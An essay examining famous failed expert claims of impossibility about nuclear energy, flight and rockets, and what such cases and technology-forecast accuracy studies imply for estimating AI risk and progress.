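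In *The Precipice*, Ord dates this idea to the morning after Rutherford's speech, but it may have come later. The historian Jardine notes in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story two ways. In one he had the idea on September 12, as soon as he read the report, and in the other he fretted over the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. She prefers the later date, partly because he had a heavy cold in September, but admits that this is a guess.

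The date matters less than the fact that Szilard still had no element that could sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate, beryllium, can't sustain one, and it looked promising only because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He then wanted to test all 92 elements and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000. Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard did patent the chain reaction in 1934, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret because he believed that it could lead to violent explosions.

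Szilard's experiments on indium, another candidate, had failed, and on December 21, 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. Szilard heard the news in January and quickly telegraphed the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

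For more than five years after Rutherford's speech, there was little evidence that anyone could release nuclear energy on a large scale. Even Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction, stopped believing in it for a few weeks. The first nuclear chain reaction began in Chicago on December 2, 1942, a little over nine years after the speech and five years after Rutherford died.

### Fermi's ten percent

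Fission made a chain reaction much more plausible, but only if the splitting nuclei gave off new neutrons. Szilard thought they must, and he wanted physicists to keep the subject secret from Germany. Early in 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to talk to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission would emit neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked him for a number, and he said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him that his "remote" chance of dying was 10%.

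The story has become popular in writing about AI risk. Ord, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky all use it, and so does *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story comes from Szilard, who took part in the disagreement and was recalling it about two decades later.

Even if every word is accurate, Fermi did not call a chain reaction impossible; he gave it a 10% chance. He had thought of the idea independently and had already discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. Aird points out that events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have been unlucky. Nobody can tell from a single forecast whether his estimate was wrong. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky concedes that 10% may have been a reasonable estimate in Fermi's position. Every route to a bomb may have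 depended on the Earth having enough uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits easily. With much less of it, nuclear weapons might have been almost impossible.

Fermi's phrase "remote possibility" was a worse failure than his forecast, because someone who heard only the phrase would probably have guessed a figure far below his 10% and dropped the matter. Szilard believed that they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he himself took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

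An experiment settled part of the question within weeks. After wealthier friends asked how sure he was that it would work, Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor and rented a gram of radium. On March 3, 1939, he and Walter Zinn used it with a block of beryllium to fire slow neutrons at uranium. They looked for fast neutrons coming out, which could come only from fission, and saw them in a single afternoon. Fermi's own experiment, using the same neutron source, found them too. The earlier arithmetic on the value of information favors studies like this one, which cost very little and changed what the people who knew the result did next.

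### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

Detecting the neutrons didn't prove that a chain reaction would keep going. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson next tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons down so that uranium-235 captures them more easily. They found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed and concluded that uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them they were wrong. The water absorbed too many neutrons, and if they used less of it, the uranium would absorb more without splitting. Placzek suggested replacing the water with helium. Szilard thought of graphite, and by early July 1939 his calculations looked promising.

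Readers of *Scientific American* knew nothing of those calculations in May 1940, when the magazine printed a one-page article titled *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940). It reported that Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had tried to start a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water. Instead of building up, the reaction "runs down and stops like an unwound clock".

According to Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry*, the article argued that fission releases neutrons that move too fast to split many more atoms, so the number of neutrons dwindles. Sandberg, who has written with Ord about flawed safety arguments, at first suspected a modern forgery because the article so closely resembled current reassurances about AI. He found that it was real and considers it an honest account of what people knew at the time.

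The French team had warned that the result might hold only for their own experiment. Harrington reported the warning, but added that most scientists thought the result "very likely true in general". It was not, because the ordinary water in the tank absorbed too many of the neutrons it was slowing, as notes on the article at Fermat's Library explain. Placzek had pointed out this problem the year before. Heavy water and very pure graphite absorb far fewer neutrons, so they work better as moderators, the materials used to slow neutrons. The Chicago team used graphite. The makers of the bomb instead used nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, in which even fast neutrons can sustain the reaction. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, just over five years after Harrington told readers not to worry.

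### Newcomb, Kelvin and the flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the most careful of the famous arguments against airplanes in *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article in the September 1901 issue of *McClure's Magazine*. He refused to answer the title's question with a plain no, because critics would answer with a list of philosophers who had wrongly declared things impossible. He proposed to look at the mechanics instead.

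Newcomb's main argument was that flight gets harder as machines get larger. If one flying machine is twice as long, wide and high as another of the same design, it has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area. Its engine would be between four and eight times as powerful. Newcomb saw the same limit in nature. The largest flier he could name was the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to take off after a big meal. He expected the first successful machine to be built by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would need a new metal or a new force.

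The geometry is correct, but it doesn't lead to his conclusion. Lift depends on wing area, but it also grows with the square of speed. A machine with eight times the weight and four times the wing area needs twice as much lift from each square meter of wing, so it has to fly about 41% faster. This takes a more powerful engine, which makes size a handicap, but Newcomb never calculated how large a machine could be before the handicap became too great. He also described a metal that could form a sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. An aluminum sheet of that size would weigh about 1.1 tons but would be far too floppy. Wilbur and Orville Wright didn't need such a metal, because they stretched cloth over a braced wooden frame.

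Newcomb also thought that a flying machine would drop as soon as its engine stopped. He should have known better, because Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glider flights before a fatal crash in 1896.

Some of his later statements were more cautious, and others were less so. In October 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a piloted machine from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it fell into the river. On October 22, Newcomb asked in *The Independent* whether flight might be one of those problems "with which men can never cope", but added that past experience did not make this a necessary conclusion, according to a passage reproduced by Today in Science History. The Wrights flew eight weeks later, on December 17. But Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, written after a long-distance flight in 1911, quotes Newcomb as claiming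 a complete demonstration that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances by air. The sentence appears in a book he published in 1906, when the Wrights had already flown 24 miles.

Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the day, is even better known for dismissing flight. Many lists have him declaring in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but the quotation is doubtful. In *The Wright Flyer*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, Mr. Miskatonic complained that sources quoting Kelvin on flight mostly cite one another, and found a source for only one of the quotations. It comes from an 1896 letter to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who was trying to revive an aeronautical society, according to the University of Houston. Kelvin told him that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation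 other than ballooning", in the wording given by Quotewise, and that he expected no good results from the trials he had heard about. Kelvin was giving a firm opinion and declining to take an interest, but he did not claim to have proved anything.

*The New York Times* was ruder. Its editorial on Langley's failure in October 1903, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, called the failure a "ridiculous fiasco" and made fun of the pilot's cork jacket. The editorial's most famous line says that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one million to ten million years. *Sometimes, experts are very wrong* (2025), a blog post, repeats this as the newspaper's estimate, but the figure came from a joking comparison with how long birds took to evolve wings and should not count as an expert forecast. The post also claims that scientists reasoned from pigeons and ostriches, which makes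 Newcomb's argument sound much sillier than it was.

In a speech in France in 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. Aird observes that the only evidence for this prediction is Wright's own account, given seven years afterward, when it made a good story. Wright may have misremembered, or he may have been venting frustration after a bad day with a glider. The remark was private in any case, so it can't have misled anyone else. The brothers' next steps are better documented. Late in 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of about 200 wing shapes, and discovered that the figures they had been relying on were wrong.

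Ord writes that the list of eminent scientists who dismissed flight has become a cliché, but he names none of them. Aird looked up two quotations from a similar list that Yudkowsky had cited and could confirm only one.

### Rockets

On January 13, 1920, *The New York Times* claimed in an editorial that a rocket would not work in space because it would have nothing to push against. It added that Robert Goddard, an American physicist who had suggested that a rocket could reach the Moon, seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward, so it doesn't need air to push on. Goddard had already shown this by firing rocket chambers in a near vacuum. The newspaper published a correction on July 17, 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. The mistake was a journalist's, about physics that had been in textbooks for two centuries,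 so it is weak evidence of how far to trust physicists.

The British astronomer Richard Woolley is a more serious case. In 1936 he reviewed a book on space travel for *Nature* and called its plans "essentially impracticable". The book's author had asked readers to remember that people once thought airplanes impossible too, and Woolley was unmoved by this. In January 1956, when he arrived in London to become Astronomer Royal, he told reporters that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, 21 months later. (Lists of bad predictions often credit his predecessor, Harold Spencer Jones, with saying that "space travel is bunk" just before Sputnik, but they seldom name an original source.)

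Woolley's reason in 1956 was mainly financial. He doubted that anyone would pay for space travel, and he thought astronomers would learn more by spending the money on telescopes. He may have been right about the telescopes, but he was an authority on stars and had no special knowledge of what two rival governments would pay to beat each other into space.

### Nerve, imagination and Sandberg's conditions

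The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, people have the relevant facts but won't accept what follows from them. Clarke's examples include Newcomb, since the Wrights used materials and engines that others could have made in 1901. In a failure of imagination, people reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for an important fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's examples include Rutherford, because nobody knew about fission in 1933. Szilard didn't know about it either, but he asked what would happen if some element behaved that way.

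Yudkowsky makes a harsher distinction, between pessimism that was reasonable on the evidence of the time and pessimism that scientists just made up. He puts the dismissals of flight in the second group. That may be fair to Kelvin, but Newcomb at least offered an argument that others could check. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, as an example of the first group. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think such flat crystals were too unstable to exist, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one. Another commenter replied that the theory was still essentially right, because a loose sheet readily scrolls up, and that people had forgotten they could put the sheet on a backing.

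The graphene case fits a more practical test from Sandberg. He asks when a negative result, such as an experiment in which a chain reaction dies out, can justify a general claim that something won't happen. He gives three conditions:

1. Nobody can change the conditions under which the result holds.
2. The result extrapolates smoothly to other conditions.
3. The impossible thing bears on the danger.

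Sandberg joins these with "or", as if any one of them were enough. But when someone uses an impossibility to argue for safety, the third seems necessary, and at least one of the first two must hold as well. The table applies his test and Clarke's categories to the main cases.

| Claim | What was true | Why it didn't settle the matter | Clarke's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933: no useful power from the atom | Proton beams use more energy than they yield | Conditions changed: neutrons and uranium replaced protons and lithium | Imagination |
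| Harrington, 1940: no runaway chain reaction | The reaction died out in uranium under ordinary water | Conditions changed: graphite, purified uranium-235 and plutonium | Mostly imagination |
| Newcomb, 1901: no machine able to carry a man without a new metal or force | Larger machines have less wing area for their weight | The trend didn't extrapolate to an insect-sized limit, since machines could fly faster | Nerve |
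| *New York Times*, 1920: no rockets in space | Nothing relevant | The physics was wrong from the start | Neither |
| Woolley, 1956: no space travel | It would be extremely expensive | Conditions changed: governments decided to pay | Nerve |

Fermi and Wilbur Wright are missing from the table because neither publicly claimed that anything was impossible. Kelvin's letter is missing because it contains no result to extend.

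Some claims of impossibility are correct. Newcomb's favorite example was squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians have proved that this can't be done, and better tools can't get around the proof because the problem allows only those two. Newcomb used this example against people who say, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". His logic is sound, and it applies equally to anyone who infers from the Wrights' success that superintelligence must be possible. But flight was an engineering problem, and engineers can change almost everything about how they attempt it.

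Newcomb's article also illustrates the third condition. He argued that even a working airplane could not compete with trains and ships on cost. This was a good prediction for freight for decades, but it had no bearing on how dangerous airplanes might be. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, when hardly anyone was shipping goods by air. Sandberg makes the same point about language models, which sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. He writes that proofs that they will always hallucinate may be correct, but the same results apply to people, who can be very dangerous even if they are often wrong.

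## How much do the failed claims of impossibility prove?

Writers on AI risk differ in how much they conclude from the stories about flight and nuclear energy. Toby Ord's conclusion is the most limited. In a passage that Michael Aird quotes in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Ord says that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a good reason to be skeptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it", because the scientists' track record isn't good enough. He accepts the dismissals as evidence, but doesn't think they are strong enough to rely on when being wrong could kill everyone.

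Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further. He predicts that there will be no "fire alarm" for AI as capable as people, meaning no clear sign that convinces everyone it is close before somebody has built it. He says technology has not usually developed with such a warning, and gives flight and nuclear engineering as examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story of Fermi's "remote possibility" to support similar claims.

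Ord is right only if experts' dismissals fail often enough to matter when the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky's "usually" is a much stronger claim, because it requires surprise to be the norm.

### Four failures out of how many?

Aird agrees with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude, but thinks their examples support those conclusions less well than they imply. They use only four (Rutherford, Fermi, nuclear engineering in general, and the Wrights). The writers probably took these from one another, and they chose them because the experts had been wrong. Aird considers this selection effect a more serious problem than the small number of examples. One commenter had defended small samples by pointing out that someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot from weighing one. That is true if the jelly baby is picked at random, but someone who searched the packet for the heaviest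 one would learn much less about the rest.

Aird compares two extreme possibilities, that experts' forecasts about technology are right 99% of the time or only 1% of the time. Four chosen failures do little to help decide between them. The table illustrates this by assuming that experts have made 1,000 claims of impossibility, and it adds a third possibility, that experts are wrong only once in 1,000 claims.

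| Share of claims that are wrong | Expected failures in 1,000 claims | Chance that there are at least four to find | Chance that four claims drawn at random are all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| 1% | 10 | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 1 in a trillion |

Someone who looks for four failed claims of impossibility will almost certainly find them, whether experts who make such claims are nearly always wrong or nearly always right. Finding them is therefore almost no help in telling which is true. If four claims were drawn at random and all had failed, that would practically rule out the possibility that experts are nearly always right.

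The third row shows that chosen cases are some evidence. If experts had made only 1,000 such claims and were wrong once in 1,000, there would probably be fewer than four failures to find. But if they had made 100,000 claims, the same error rate would produce about 100 failures. Nobody knows how many claims of impossibility experts have made, so we can't work out an error rate from the famous failures.

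Aird also suggests that clear cases may be hard to find, since several writers keep returning to the same rather murky ones. One reply was that a determined critic can find a reason to discount almost any prediction, and that these four are probably no more flawed than the average prediction of the 20th century. This is a reasonable complaint, because the results depend heavily on the rules for counting. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky asked readers for cases in which scientists were wrongly pessimistic for good reasons. He suggested leaving out any technology that took more than about seventy years to arrive, which is generous to the pessimists. Apart from Fermi's estimate, he could think of only one famous case, Kelvin's calculation of the Sun's age. Readers added continental drift, which geologists resisted while nobody could explain how continents moved, and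 the old argument that the Earth must be still because the stars don't appear to shift as it travels. However many cases a search like this finds, it can't show how often such pessimism is wrong.

### The most important inventions

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, offered a better defense of the chosen cases, arguing that even hand-picked examples are informative if they come from a small enough group. If there have been only 100 really important inventions, and two of them, airplanes and nuclear weapons, took almost the whole world by surprise, the chance that the next important one will do the same is at least 2%. Aird called this a good point that he had not considered.

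However, the share of great inventions that experts dismissed differs from the share of dismissals that were wrong. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 ideas, and ten of them worked and became ten of the 100 most important inventions. Experts would then have dismissed 10% of the great inventions, but only 1% of their dismissals would have been wrong. Kokotajlo's 2% is a figure of the first kind, so it applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence is going to arrive, which a skeptic denies. The figure is a good reason not to expect much warning, which makes it more useful to Yudkowsky than to Ord.

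Kokotajlo also proposed a fairer sample. The research group AI Impacts had collected technological advances that broke sharply with earlier trends, and someone could check how many of them had surprised experts. But that sample would still contain only advances that happened. To find out how often claims of impossibility are wrong, researchers would have to collect the claims first and then check whether each one turned out to be right.

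### The same argument in reverse

People who aren't worried about AI often argue that fears about it are probably baseless, because people once feared coffee, trains and the millennium bug, and civilization survived all three. This looks like a bad argument, since people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, but it has the same form as the argument from Rutherford and the Wrights. Each side picks cases in which the other side's predecessors were wrong and invites the listener to assume that such mistakes are common, without counting the cases in which those predecessors were right.

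Neither argument is evidence of how often people are wrong. Both refute claims of complete certainty, but that is easier to do, and it matters little because few people make such claims.

The two arguments differ in how much each has to prove. Suppose a complete survey of past warnings of disaster found that 95% were false alarms. A listener who knew nothing else about the next warning should still give it a 5% chance of being right, which is ample reason to look into it if the disaster would be vast. If a survey of claims of impossibility found that 99% were correct, the remaining 1% might also be reason enough. Both surveys could favor the skeptics without removing the case for research, which depends mostly on Price's point that one kind of error would do more harm than the other, and very little on the stories.

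The first survey would matter much more if the proposal were a ban, because a 95% rate of false alarms would then mean giving up nineteen harmless technologies for every dangerous one.

A list of past scares can also make warnings look less justified than they were. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug before January 2000, and a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterward. The list also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

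Experts do exaggerate dangers, though. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asks experts how likely various harmful political events are. Its paper *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that the experts gave such events an average probability of about 45% over four surveys, while only 22% took place. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%. If AI experts exaggerated by the same factor of four as in that survey, a 10% estimate of catastrophe should come down to about 2.5%.

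### Claims of impossibility that held

Inventors have tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, one that keeps doing work without a source of energy. They have all failed because energy is conserved, so no machine can give out more than it takes in. Yudkowsky gives two similar examples of correct skepticism in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. One is the doubt about Uri Geller, a performer who said he could bend spoons with his mind. The other is the rejection of "hydrino" theory, according to which hydrogen has a hidden low-energy state that could supply cheap power.

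These claims differ in two ways from the famous ones that failed. First, they rest on laws that physicists have tested in many other settings and that apply to every design. An inventor would have to disprove those laws, whereas the Wrights only had to build a better wing. Second, nature contained examples of what Newcomb and Rutherford thought people could not do. Birds fly despite being heavier than air, and nuclear reactions power the Sun, but nobody has found a perpetual motion machine in nature.

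By both tests, the claim that machines could never be as intelligent as people looks more like the ones that failed. No known law of physics forbids such machines, and the human brain shows that matter can be arranged to think. But this doesn't show that anything far more intelligent than people is possible, or that it would be dangerous. A skeptic can still reasonably say that superintelligence is very hard to build.

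Many other dismissals have probably proved correct because the idea, though physically possible, was too expensive or difficult, or nobody wanted it enough. People forget these dismissals because nothing happened. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included human hibernation lasting months or years and mining with nuclear explosives. Anyone who said in 1967 that neither would happen by 2000 was right, but writers on failed predictions have no reason to quote a correct dismissal.

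### How accurate are technology forecasts?

Kahn and Wiener's list is a better kind of evidence because researchers can check every forecast in it instead of only the embarrassing ones. Albright (2002) did this in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* by asking eight experts to grade the 100 forecasts on a five-point scale. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) says the experts judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, so Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident.

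*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter standard. It counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. If someone predicted in 1990 that a device would exist in 2000, it had to appear between 1997 and 2003. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), this first sample had 310 forecasts. For a larger follow-up in 2012, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts and could verify 1,055.

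Muehlhauser's employer, the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, later paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and checked 435 of them, using the same 30% rule unless a forecast gave its own range of dates. Success rates ranged from 18% for forecasts about the economy to 41% for those about population. Only 10 of the 61 forecasts made by asking experts succeeded, but nearly all 61 came from a single 1964 report. That report also worded some forecasts strangely, such as its prediction that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although armies had been using the bazooka since 1942.

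The best results come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti had ten senior Army technologists judge 81 forecasts about the year 2020, taken from writings of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. The judges found the forecasts 76% true on average, according to the pair's article in War on the Rocks. But the standard was easier to meet. A technology counted if it had passed its tests or was on sale anywhere by 2020, so forecasts weren't marked down when the technology arrived early.

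| Study | Forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | About 45% overall; about 80% for computers and communication, under 50% for other fields |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 128 about technology, ten or more years ahead | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for about 2020 | 76% |

These figures don't show how often claims of impossibility fail, because nearly all the forecasts are predictions that something would happen. When Kahn and Wiener were wrong, they had usually expected too much. The studies also don't suggest that forecasters are generally too pessimistic. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. They also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, although experts were worse than statistical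 methods at predicting when.

Two other studies come closer. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked Americans' predictions and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change did no better or worse than predictions of change, and expertise made little difference. Predicting no change was therefore unreliable, though it is a weaker claim than saying that something is impossible. Kott and Perconti mention a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care, written in 1981. Its forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to, and by 2011 five of the 18 predictions had proved wrong. Between none and five of the nine negative predictions therefore failed, so their error rate was somewhere between zero and 56%.

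Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed this research and concluded that it is hard to learn much from it. Old forecasts are often too vague to check. One from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a program that only played good chess would count. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, because getting half of your predictions right is excellent if you claimed to be 50% sure of each and terrible if you claimed to be certain. He was also unconvinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used for comparison, so it isn't clear how hard the forecasts they studied were to get right.

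### The lowest credence that "impossible" can justify

Psychologists have measured how often people are right when they say they are certain. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1977 experiment in which people who were 100% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions were right only 70% to 85% of the time. Alexander (2017), in *Probability and Predictions*, summarizes similar experiments, in which people who put their chance of error at 1 in 100,000 were wrong about 15% of the time, and those who put it at 1 in a million were wrong about 5% of the time.

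Those error rates are probably higher than a physicist's would be when talking about physics. A quiz writer can choose misleading questions, and many people miss the textbook's example because they confuse absinthe with amethyst.

Philip Tetlock's research is closer to the case of the confident expert. He collected 82,361 predictions from 284 specialists in politics, economics and related fields. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance went on to happen. The figure is less damning than it sounds, because the experts used a coarse scale. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that they rated each of three outcomes from 0 to 10. A zero could therefore mean "impossible" or "a few percent", and "little chance" could mean 10%. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper on the same project, says that reviewers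 often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

None of this research measures how often experts are wrong when they call a technology impossible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that a good record in one field doesn't guarantee a good record in another. Still, if all someone knows is that an expert has called a technology impossible, their estimate of the chance that it will arrive should roughly match how often such claims are wrong. About 1% seems a sensible minimum, since it is well below the error rates for quizzes and politics and is consistent with nearly all such claims being correct. An estimate of one in a million would require believing that experts could make a million such claims and be wrong about once, and no group of forecasters has shown anything like that accuracy.

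Suppose an expert says that superintelligence can't arrive within ten years. As in the earlier example, we assume a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The table shows what different error rates would mean for the $10 billion research program, which is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

| How often such claims are wrong | Risk of catastrophe over the decade | Share of the risk that $10 billion of research must remove |
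|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | More than all of it |

So a modest error rate is enough to support the research, but a very small one is not. Experts can push the rate below 1% by giving reasons that others can check, as physicists do with perpetual motion, but not by reputation alone. The rate should go up when other experts disagree, as they do about AI.

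## How have predictions about what AI cannot do fared?

Claims that AI cannot do certain things go back to the 1960s, and they are more relevant to superintelligence than similar claims about airplanes. Several of the best known have proved wrong. Many confident promises about AI have also failed, some missing their predicted dates by decades.

### Chess, Go and language models

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most famous early skeptic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he noted that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He argued that good players sense which part of the board matters, and that a program following explicit rules can't reproduce that intuition. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the day, and his wording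 supports him. The broader doubt that a computer could match the best players lasted until May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but Deep Blue won in a different way, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, *The New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. This was a reasonable forecast, because a typical position in Go offers about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, so Deep Blue's method could not have looked far enough ahead. Google DeepMind instead trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to judge positions and suggest moves. In March 2016, less than 19 years after the forecast, its system AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best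 players, by four games to one.

Claims about language models have failed faster. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. He said even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer a question about this example, although one right answer doesn't show that a model understands physical objects in general, which was LeCun's larger concern. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet in January 2023 that no AI would reliably earn A's on his exams before 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm.

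The most recent case is from mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the rapid progress that followed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

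### How the scored forecasts turned out

These cases are hand-picked, like the stories about flight and nuclear energy. Scored forecasts are better evidence, because researchers record them before anyone knows the answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) answered questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

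| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, since faster progress in language models raises every score at once, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

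The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. They thought a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue.

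Todd, a writer who expects rapid progress in AI, scored a later set of forecasts in October 2026, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check, and that it would score 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel he had joined. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

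He blames his misses partly on how he extrapolated from past progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a gain of two points, when it was a doubling and the next few doublings would add far more points.

Some forecasts were accurate, and others predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exact. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with measured progress and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July.

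| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year, combined, by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
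| Survey scored by Epoch AI | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |

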